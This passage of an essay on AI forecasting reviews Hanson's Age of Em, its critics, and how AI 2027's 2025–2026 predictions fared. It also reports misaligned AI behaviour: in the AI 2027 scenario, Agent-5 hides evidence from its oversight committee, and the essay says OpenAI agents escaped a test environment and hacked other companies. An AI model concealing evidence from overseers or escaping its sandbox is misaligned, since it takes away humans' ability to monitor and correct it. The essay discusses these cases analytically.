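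Hanson assumes that brain emulations, or ems, are cheap, that nobody understands brains well enough to change them beyond a few small tweaks, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. He then applies standard economics, social science and physics to many areas of life and combines the results into one consistent scenario. Where the evidence doesn't settle a detail, he chooses the most likely option, or sometimes the one that is easiest to analyze. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

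Under these assumptions, the hardest part of Vinge's claim doesn't apply. Vinge argued that only an equal can know what a mind will decide, and ems are roughly people's equals in everything but speed. In the 1998 list discussion, he wrote that the most conservative form of uploading (making such copies) gives only weak superhumanity. Hanson's book therefore can't refute Vinge's claim about strongly superhuman minds, but it is relevant to the other argument for unknowability, that conditions will change too fast and too much for existing models to hold.

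### From cheap copies to devout workaholics

Hanson's central argument starts with the supply of labor. If renting the hardware for one em costs $10 a day and a good programmer earns $300, anyone who controls a programmer em can copy it and offer the copy's work for $200. Somebody else can then offer another copy for $100. Copying remains profitable as long as each copy earns more than its hardware costs, so wages fall toward $10. Programmers' wages can stay high today because it takes more than twenty years to raise and train another programmer. Hanson expects almost all em wages to fall within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who can compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks.

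Low wages then determine which people have copies. An em whose work is worth $9 a day can't pay for its hardware, while one whose work is worth $11 can, so a small difference in productivity may decide whether a person has a billion copies or none. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one original person. He thinks typical ems would be as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic gold medalists.

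Hanson infers ems' attitudes partly from this selection. He expects ems to tend to be married, religious, conscientious and agreeable, traits he associates with productivity, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. He also thinks poor societies value honor, order, hierarchy and religion more than rich ones do, and leisure and variety less. Because ems' pay is low, he expects their values to shift the same way.

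The reasoning about selection is strong because it doesn't require knowing what most people would choose. If only one person in ten thousand agreed to have copies working at such wages, that would still be about 800,000 people worldwide, far more than the thousand Hanson needs. But governments could restrict copying. Hanson replies that this would take strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage. That reply is a forecast about politics, and it is much less certain than his forecast about wages.

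The arguments that ems would be religious and married because they are productive and poorly paid are also weaker. A trait that is common among productive workers needn't be common among the thousand most productive people, just as the best basketball player is rarely the tallest. Married people may earn more today for reasons that don't apply to ems, such as having a spouse to look after the children. The argument from poverty has a further problem, because Hanson's ems are poor only in that they earn little more than they cost to run. They need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. If farmers were devout because harvests failed and children died, ems might have no similar reason to be devout.

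Hanson also forecasts that "spurs" would do most work. An em would make these copies of itself at the start of a workday and end or retire them by its close. Ems would see a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death. Children would be rare and something like celebrities, since so many later copies would know the details of their lives. Hanson thinks that demand for sex and lasting couples "likely persists", although ems don't need sex to reproduce. He also thinks a return to religion and ritual is likely, "perhaps" with more group singing, and notes that churches would need to clarify their doctrine on the sins of copies.

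Hanson's forecasts use words such as "likely" and "perhaps", so they would be hard to score even if brain emulations arrived. His general claim is the modest one that past forecasters have shown people can "at least dimly foresee" the social effects of disruptive technologies. The scored predictions of the science fiction writers fit that description reasonably well.

### Three modes of growth

Hanson also has a historical reason to expect a new kind of economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modeled world output over two million years, using 54 data points based mainly on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. A combination of three exponential modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The table also lists the values that Hanson's book associates with each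 mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | Sharing, consensus, leisure, travel, variety |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | Honor, order, hierarchy, religion, work |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 | A drift back toward forager values as people get richer |
| Next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Unknown | For ems, farmer values again, except about sex |

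The 6.3 years is the doubling time that industry was approaching. The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years, a gap the model accounts for by treating the change from farming to industry as slow and still incomplete. Hanson calculated the last row by assuming that the next jump in speed would resemble earlier ones. Farming grew 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by 246 gives 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks.

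This estimate is less precise than it looks. A sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but gives a next doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The three-mode model also gave 1976 and 1996 as sample dates for the next transition, and both had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The abstract of a later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, concludes only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who has modeled similar data wrote that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal argument because the data are so bad.

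Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, criticized the growth forecast in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It. Hanson's book estimates that the em economy would double every month, partly because a 3D printer can already print about half of its own parts in three days. Caplan replied that zoning rules or a shortage of one natural resource could slow everything down, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry.

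Caplan's doubts about speed seem reasonable, but they barely weaken the forecast about wages. That forecast requires only that owners can make copies faster than the economy creates work for them, which could happen in an economy that doubles every ten years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that science advances by finding mechanisms that explain many observations, not by assuming that the next era will resemble earlier ones. This is a good objection to the last row of the table, but not to the reasoning about copies, which does rest on a mechanism.

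Caplan also disputes the column of values. He says that rich people and rich societies are socially more liberal but economically more conservative, so income and conservatism are hardly correlated overall. Hanson replied that he had explained which kind of conservatism he meant and had cited studies linking nations' wealth to their culture. Comparing nations suits his purpose better than comparing individuals, but it doesn't show that a rich society that became poor would return to its old values.

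### What a forager could have foreseen

We can try Hanson's method on past transitions, where we know what happened. Suppose that twelve thousand years ago a visitor told a forager that people would learn to bury seeds, wait several months, and get many times as much food from the same land. Unlike the Stone Age speaker in the story of the wheel, the forager would then have the necessary concept, just as Hanson's readers have the concept of an em. The forager could infer that people would stay near their fields, store the harvest, and guard it against their neighbors. The forager could also infer that more food would mean more surviving children, until food was scarce again. For most of the farming era, these predictions would have been right, and Hanson reasons about em wages in the same way.

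The forager would have been more likely to go wrong by asking whether anyone would want to live as a farmer. Farming supported more people, and farmers took over most of the good land, even though farming meant duller food and long days of repetitive work. A forager who valued leisure and variety might have expected people to try it and give it up. Hanson thinks strong cultural pressure was needed to turn foragers into farmers. If so, the forager should have asked which values would help a farming group grow and which would hold it back.

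Kings, coinage and written law would have been much harder to foresee, because the forager had no concept of them and the visitor didn't mention them. Hindsight also makes the exercise too easy. An equally clever forager might have argued that stored food would end war, since nobody would be hungry enough to fight.

The forager would probably have had more time than we will to correct mistakes. In Hanson's model, the change to farming was sharper than the change to industry, because farming competed with hunting for land and labor, while industry and farming complemented each other. Even so, the farming population had been growing for several millennia before it became dominant. Ems would compete directly with human workers, so their takeover might also be sharp, but it would happen in an economy that doubles every month.

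### A Singularity in the past

A few writers think people have already lived through a Singularity. On September 13, 1998, Damien Sullivan told the Extropians list that the market already combines human minds into larger intelligences. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. The United States had assembled an enormous organization to reach the Moon, then dissolved it when the country could no longer support the effort. Sullivan granted that a chief executive's consciousness is only human, but argued that the executive's decisions draw on more prior thinking than one mind could do. He concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the Singularity had already happened.

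If companies count as superhuman minds, they are evidence against the premise that only an equal can know what a mind will decide. People predict a lot about companies, including that they will usually try to cut costs. But companies consist of people who think in ordinary ways and can explain their part of the work, and nobody knows whether a strongly superhuman mind could explain its own.

Sullivan also raised the possibility that direct links between brains might dissolve people into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income. A forecast like Hanson's could then be right about wages and growth rates and still miss the most important change in people's lives.

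The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), identifies the Singularity with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. By his account, it had all the expected features. Technology grew so unpredictably that even geniuses couldn't extrapolate it far ahead. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of space and time, and life changed in disorienting ways. Markets and bureaucracies became vast, ever-expanding systems for processing information, largely regardless of the effect on the people inside them. DeLong, who took up the argument, adds that working life has become almost unrecognizable since 1750, even in the oldest professions.

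Industrialization is a fair test of the argument from speed, with mixed results. People in 1750 mostly failed to foresee the society of 1918, but people in 1918 could understand it, and much of what they did, such as moving to find better-paid work, would have made sense to their ancestors. The comparison does not test Vinge's main argument, because nobody in 1918 was more intelligent than everyone in 1750.

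The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a much later date. In a post quoted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026), he says that the Singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he expects that if he proves another theorem, it will be for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needs him to prove it. Someone in 2006 could have predicted the housework quite well, but would have had more trouble predicting his reasons for doing mathematics.

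### Would ems stay human?

Hanson's forecasts about love and religion depend on ems keeping human minds. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubted they would. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander had accepted nearly all of the book's claims about what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. They disagreed about how likely that was and how good such a world would be, and Hanson claimed less expertise on both questions. But one of Alexander's objections was to the forecast itself. He expected companies to reduce ems' sexual desire almost immediately, and to leave them "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Such ems would no longer fall in love or want anything except to finish the current task.

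Hanson answered that human habits survived because they helped people compete, so employers would be more likely to adapt them than remove them. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one misses. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, which love and sex can help them do.

This is good evidence about people whose brains nobody can edit, but weaker evidence about ems, because today's employers can't remove the need for breaks and see what happens. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that the reward for a useful change would be huge. If a modified em did the same work with 10% less processing, its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers could charge 5% of that industry's wages as a license fee. If the em era lasts one or two calendar years, as Hanson expects, a laboratory of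 kilo-ems would also have one or two thousand years of its own time for research. Hanson assumes that brains would stay too complicated to redesign throughout that period. In a review of the book, Bayesian Investor (2016) traces its most uncertain assumptions to the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence, which seems right.

Caplan thought ems could lose most of their recognizable humanity without any editing. Employers might choose to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. They might also threaten ems with pain, as Stalin threatened his nuclear scientists with execution. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. Historians still use people today as a guide to understanding the men in the United States, France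 and Germany who worked about 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850. Hanson has the better evidence about skilled work, although the studies he relies on cover nothing close to a legal system that allowed owners to torture and delete workers.

### Five random pages

To find out how much depended on this disagreement, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan reported in *Hanson's Predictions* that he had expected at least 90% of the details to be wrong but now thought Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

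Hanson recounted the results in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four of Caplan's 23 comments as misreadings, quibbles or cases that Caplan couldn't judge. Caplan agreed with Hanson in 7 of the remaining 19 and disagreed in 12, which made Hanson 63% wrong. Six of the disagreements came from the idea that ems would be robot-like. Hanson calculated that without that idea he would be 31% wrong. That figure counts all six as correct. Excluding them would make him wrong on 6 of 13, or 46%.

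The test measures only whether one economist found the inferences plausible, but it does show how closely the forecasts are connected. If 20 forecasts each had an independent 80% chance of being right, about 16 would probably come true. When many depend on one assumption about motives, most can fail together, and adding detail to the scenario doesn't reduce that risk.

Caplan also complained that the book contains very little about biological humans. Hanson answered that very little happens to them during such a short era. He expects them to lose their wages but perhaps live comfortably on investments, as retirees do now. Although forecasters know ordinary people better than they know ems, he considers the humans' fate harder to predict because they would be marginal to the em economy.

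Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own. If about a hundred generations pass in one calendar year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Over two years it is about 63%. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the em era. Caplan answered that the danger arises within the era Hanson describes and that Hanson hadn't said what was wrong with the argument (Econlib, 2016).

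The 0.5% figure is invented and needn't stay constant. As ems grow richer, human property becomes a smaller share of the total and less worth stealing. But Caplan is right that how far ahead we can predict depends on how fast the minds involved live, so predicting that ems will respect human property for a year means predicting that a custom will last a hundred generations.

### AI before emulations

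Hanson's forecast depends on AI being less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so that employers still want human-like minds for most jobs. In 2019 he thought this was very likely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, and that the AI boom at the time didn't look different from earlier ones. He was less confident in *When will computers be smarter than humans*, which he wrote when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news. He guessed then that emulations were only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

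By late 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, but AI was doing a large amount of skilled work. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Hanson's assumption therefore looks very likely false. AI might speed up brain research enough to produce ems soon, but the ems would have to compete with machines that already did many of the jobs they could do.

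Hanson defended the scenario against a version of this problem in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He argued that any one team is very unlikely to invent general AI in a single leap, so ems would probably still find some work. He thought the book would remain "pretty relevant" even if ems earned only 10% of world income. This is plausible for its forecast of em wages, since owners would still copy ems until wages fell. It is much less plausible for its forecasts about cities and governments, which would depend mostly on whoever controlled the other 90%. Capable AI might also find ways to redesign brains, which would undermine the assumption that ems keep human minds. Hanson discussed the subject again at a Foresight Institute event in *The Age of EM* (2026).

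His growth argument may hold up better than his forecast of ems. He suggested in the 1998 paper that a new growth mode would begin as a small part of the economy already growing at the new rate. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That is within the range of Hanson's four-exponential model, though he also warned that sectors growing faster than the economy nearly always slow down once its size limits them.

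### If ems never arrive

A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met. Suppose someone is 80% confident that most ems would be religious, and gives ems a 5% chance of being the next great change. The probability of a future dominated by religious ems is then 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. There is a 95% chance that ems won't be the next great change, in which case the forecast can't be tested and no one will ever find out whether the 80% was justified.

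The forecast can still count against strong unknowability. Hanson started from one invention and reached a definite conclusion about wages through an argument that people can criticize. Caplan rejected most of the details but accepted that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. The argument could be sound even if no one ever builds an em. It supports the claim that people can know something about a society of fast, copied human minds if one existed, but it leaves open what strongly superhuman minds would do.

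Hanson's reasoning about wages also applies to AI systems, since owners can already copy them cheaply. If they can do everything a human programmer does, competition should push the price of programming toward the cost of running them. His forecasts about marriage and group singing depend on the workers being emulations of human brains, so they don't follow for AI systems just because those systems can be copied.

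## AI 2027 as a forecast of political and company decisions

Nobody can check Hanson's forecast until somebody emulates a brain, but some of the dates in a newer forecast have already passed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could go from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to surpassing people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. Much of the story takes place inside OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is in the lead. Its main rival is a Chinese company called DeepCent, and the American and Chinese governments become increasingly involved. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who had doubted that Hanson's ems would stay human, rewrote the text to make it livelier.

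"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". It predicts both what machines will be able to do, such as write software better than any employee, and what people will decide, such as whether China's leader will nationalize AI research. The predictions about decisions are the better test of whether human choices become unknowable as machines approach human ability.

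### Where the forecasts came from

The first full draft of AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped, and the story was written again the same way. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, which can't be used to predict what a president will do. For decisions, it could draw on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy, and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games where players act as governments and companies and respond to each other's moves.

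War games can reveal moves that a single author would miss. But the players don't risk losing an election or a fortune, and volunteers probably take superhuman AI more seriously than the average official does. Kokotajlo correctly predicted one earlier political decision. His August 2021 scenario included sweeping controls on the export of AI chips, which the United States introduced in October 2022. The authors admit that the 2021 scenario also got many things wrong.

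AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest. In the story, AI takes over most AI research in 2027, and the resulting progress might be up to five times slower or faster than described. A change that takes a year in the story could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. AI 2027 gives 2027 as the most likely single year for human-level AI, but the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. It also compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go. The story gives no probabilities for particular political decisions.

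### The authors' grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Overall, the paper estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

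At that pace, an event m months into the story would happen m/0.65 months after April 2025. The rise to superintelligence starts in January 2027, or month 21, and takes about a year. Dividing by 0.65 moves the start to December 2027 and the end to the middle of 2029. The authors give the same dates, then move them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power to grow more slowly.

The 65% is less exact than it looks. It averages categories of prediction, and averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%. Progress on one important measure, the length of coding task that AI can handle, was at 66% of the forecast pace when compared with the curve the authors first published, which contained an error, and at 104% when compared with a curve their model actually produced.

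The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates in both directions. It pushed them back during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the pace in the story, and they again moved their own forecasts slightly earlier.

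METR's November 2026 measurements also show AI behind the story but advancing quickly. METR reported that the length of task that AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours for public models. AI 2027's model, run at the pace of the story, had AI completing tasks of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Going from 27 hours to 120 takes a little over two doublings, or nearly eight months at the current rate, and the higher reliability would take longer still. The real gap may be smaller, because METR used new and harder tasks and companies keep some of their best models private.

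### Decisions due by the end of 2026

Forecasts of human decisions are harder to grade, partly because OpenBrain, the leading AI company in AI 2027, is fictional. In the story, the US Defense Department steadily gives OpenBrain more work in late 2026. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google were meanwhile reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. The forecast is wrong if OpenBrain stands for Anthropic, but may be right if it stands for OpenAI. A reader of the AI 2027 authors' grades made a similar complaint, asking how they could grade the leader's lead without naming the leader.

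*AI 2027* correctly predicted that a model good at hacking would draw the government in, but this happened ten months earlier than in its story. In the story, OpenBrain first decides to keep a model from the public in January 2027, and the White House becomes alarmed a month later, mainly by the model's skill at hacking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit security flaws nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. The disclosure prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

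| Forecast decision | Date in the story | What had happened by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people use AI personal assistants, but companies adopt coding agents | Mid-2025 | Both happened | AI Futures Project |
| The leading company releases its best model as rivals catch up | Early 2026 | Mixed: Anthropic held Mythos back in April | Axios |
| The leading company secures itself against insiders and top criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Not achieved by August, in the authors' judgment | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
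| China's leader nationalizes AI research and pools the country's chips | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| The Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading company | Late 2026 | Mixed: a break with Anthropic, talks with OpenAI and Google | TechRadar |
| AI becomes a more prominent public concern | 2025–2026 | No rise by August in the survey the authors follow | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |

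Six forecasts are too few to give a meaningful success rate. The forecast that clearly succeeded was about thousands of companies each adopting a useful product, while the one that most clearly failed depended on China's General Secretary overcoming his distrust of software companies. The authors say their biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, but they suspect they chose the wrong survey to measure it, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

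These errors run in different directions. The US government reacted earlier than in the scenario, while China had not reacted in the predicted way at all. When technical progress is slower than forecast, a forecaster can correct the forecast by stretching all its dates, but no single correction would fix both of these errors.

### Ten votes

In the AI 2027 scenario, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027 warning that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, may be working against the company. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that OpenBrain's rival DeepCent is only two months behind.

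At this point *AI 2027* splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everybody. In the other, public pressure and the members' own fears lead them to vote 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and people stay in control. The committee hears the same evidence in both endings, which differ only because two members vote the other way.

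The authors say they first wrote the ending in which the committee carries on, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the same starting point, asked what would most likely leave people in control, and wrote the other ending. So they thought the committee was more likely to vote to carry on, though they didn't say by how much. The two endings mainly show how much depends on the decision, and don't seem to be an admission that nobody can predict it.

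A close vote is still hard to predict, even for someone who knows the voters well. If each of the ten members independently has a 60% chance of voting to continue, there is a 63% chance that at least six do, a 17% chance of a majority for slowing down, and a 20% chance of a tie. A forecaster who knew these probabilities and predicted a vote to continue would be wrong more than a third of the time. Real committee members also persuade one another, so the forecaster would need to know who influences whom.

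The pace of AI progress affects who sits on the committee when it votes. In AI 2027, the vote comes in October 2027, 30 months after April 2025. If AI progresses at 90% of the story's pace, the vote comes in January 2028. At 75% it comes in August 2028, during a presidential campaign, and at 65% it comes in February 2029, a few weeks after the next president takes office. Because election dates don't depend on AI progress, a moderate error in forecasting its pace can cause a large error in forecasting the politics.

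After the vote, AI 2027 faces the problem that Vinge described. It compares guessing the strategy of superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but guesses anyway on the grounds that a concrete story is more useful. In the ending where the committee carries on, Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure it never appears. The members then do what Agent-5 wants, so a forecaster who knew Agent-5's goals could predict their votes better than before.

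### Calls for a slower pace

The story contains little about the main political events of 2026, which began with an open letter on July 28. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, all at companies building advanced AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories said competition made it impossible for any company to slow down alone.

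In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later, on September 12, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

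"AI 2027" anticipated parts of this. In the scenario, an insider's warning reaches the public in October 2027. OpenBrain's competitors ask for regulation in July 2027, but they do so because they are losing, and OpenBrain has enough support from the president to ignore them. In reality, the leaders of the strongest companies asked for a slower pace themselves, about a year earlier.

The companies may still act much as they do in the story, where OpenBrain's chief executive also promises more safety work as part of a compromise that lets the company continue at almost full speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because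 he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A similar argument wins in the worse of the story's two endings. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. OpenAI temporarily paused its training in July, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. These are small but real sacrifices, and the companies in the story make none like them before the committee's vote.

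Advance forecasts of these events are scarce. On June 4, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI development, so a careful observer could have expected something like the July letter a few weeks ahead. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought only one AI safety bill, from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, had any chance before 2027. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

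Kokotajlo and his colleagues had stopped trying to put numbers on such decisions. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* announced that their dates would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. They admitted that they had implied, without much thought, that their earlier forecasts allowed for political slowdowns. The new dates are conditional forecasts, like Hanson's. This makes them clearer, but anyone who wants to know when the machines will actually arrive still has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Amodei gives a reason to treat that chance as a separate question. He thinks the probability of disaster from AI depends on what people choose to do, so it is wrong to treat it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice".

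The forecasters are now also trying to influence the decisions they forecast. AI Futures Project published proposals for slowing American AI development on August 5, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. If their warnings help cause a slowdown, the original forecast will look less accurate because people took it seriously, a problem that also affected Marx's predictions.

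### The president's changing statements

Almost any forecaster would have failed to predict Donald Trump's remarks on AI week by week in the autumn of 2026. On September 14, he dismissed the fear that AI might destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Three weeks later, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026) that he was setting up a task force on AI. In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

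A forecaster who ignored the remarks and predicted only that no binding federal rules would pass by the end of November would have done well. Trump had long resisted such rules, most Republicans in Congress followed him, and fear of falling behind China gave both a reason to continue. *AI 2027* gives its fictional president the same fear, and he too worries about AI but is unwilling to lose the race. The scenario seems to portray the president's motives more accurately than the timing of events. This is only modest evidence of foresight, because it is usually safe to predict that Washington will not pass a new law.

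That prediction is less likely to hold from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton reports that their leaders want a bill and could push one through, although the White House may resist. The story's account of late 2026 doesn't mention the congressional elections, though their date was already known. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

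### A slower forecast and the charge of false precision

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival forecast, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did and to change society over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and organizations have to rearrange their work to benefit from them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and to spend more of their work directing and checking machines. In such a future, no committee vote would decide everything, and forecasters could learn from each stage before predicting the next.

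AI has since advanced much faster than most readers of that essay would have guessed. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, so adoption can be very quick, at least in a company that makes the technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about everybody else, and the stalled legislation in Washington fits their view that institutions adapt slowly. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and three of the scenario's authors agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon.

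Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor an accepted theory from which to derive precise predictions of this kind. This is a serious objection to any probability for the committee's vote, and perhaps a reason for *AI 2027* not to give one. It is a weaker objection to the forecasts *AI 2027* made for 2025, which mostly extended measured trends.

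In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal points out a more technical problem. In one version of the forecast's model, each doubling of the length of task that AI can handle takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the model predicts infinitely long tasks within forty months, for the same reason that the simple model of self-improving machines reaches infinite speed. Such a curve produces an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start, so the date looks better supported than it is.

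Lifland answered the general charge in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk. He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true. But people can see where a specific story went wrong. *AI 2027* predicted that China would nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, so its authors could report by August that this apparently hadn't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no comparable list of dated decisions, so nobody can check their forecast in the same way.

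## Whether advanced technology could fix values in place

In *AI 2027*, two changed votes on a committee permanently decide the world's future. If decisions made around the arrival of superhuman minds last that long, the distant future may be easier to predict than the next few years, which is the reverse of Vinge's claim. Values have kept changing partly because people die and lose power to others with different ideas. Technology that removed those causes could produce lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time.

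### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom suggested something like this in the 1998 debate and called it the track hypothesis. In his view, people will create the first superintelligence, so unless they make a serious mistake it will have the values they choose. It will keep those values, because intelligence alone gives a mind no reason to drop its basic goals, and its technology will let it rearrange the world to suit them. Each set of values acts as an attractor, a state that events approach from many starting points and then don't leave. A short list of the values the makers might hold would then cover most possible futures.

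One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many park benches as possible. Vinge's principle implies that nobody could predict how it would do this, but it is easy to predict that it would eventually make a great many benches.

Forecasts based on realistic values are less definite. Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew the goal was pleasure might be unable to compute which arrangement of matter would produce the most of it. Some values also don't specify a particular outcome. If the makers mainly wanted people to run their own lives, their superintelligence might stop murderers and would-be dictators but leave marriage, work and religion alone. The forecaster would then know one rule that people lived under but very little about what they did.

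### How to preserve a goal for a million years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) how somebody could keep a set of values fixed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Society can go on changing, as long as the range of outcomes has narrowed a lot. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

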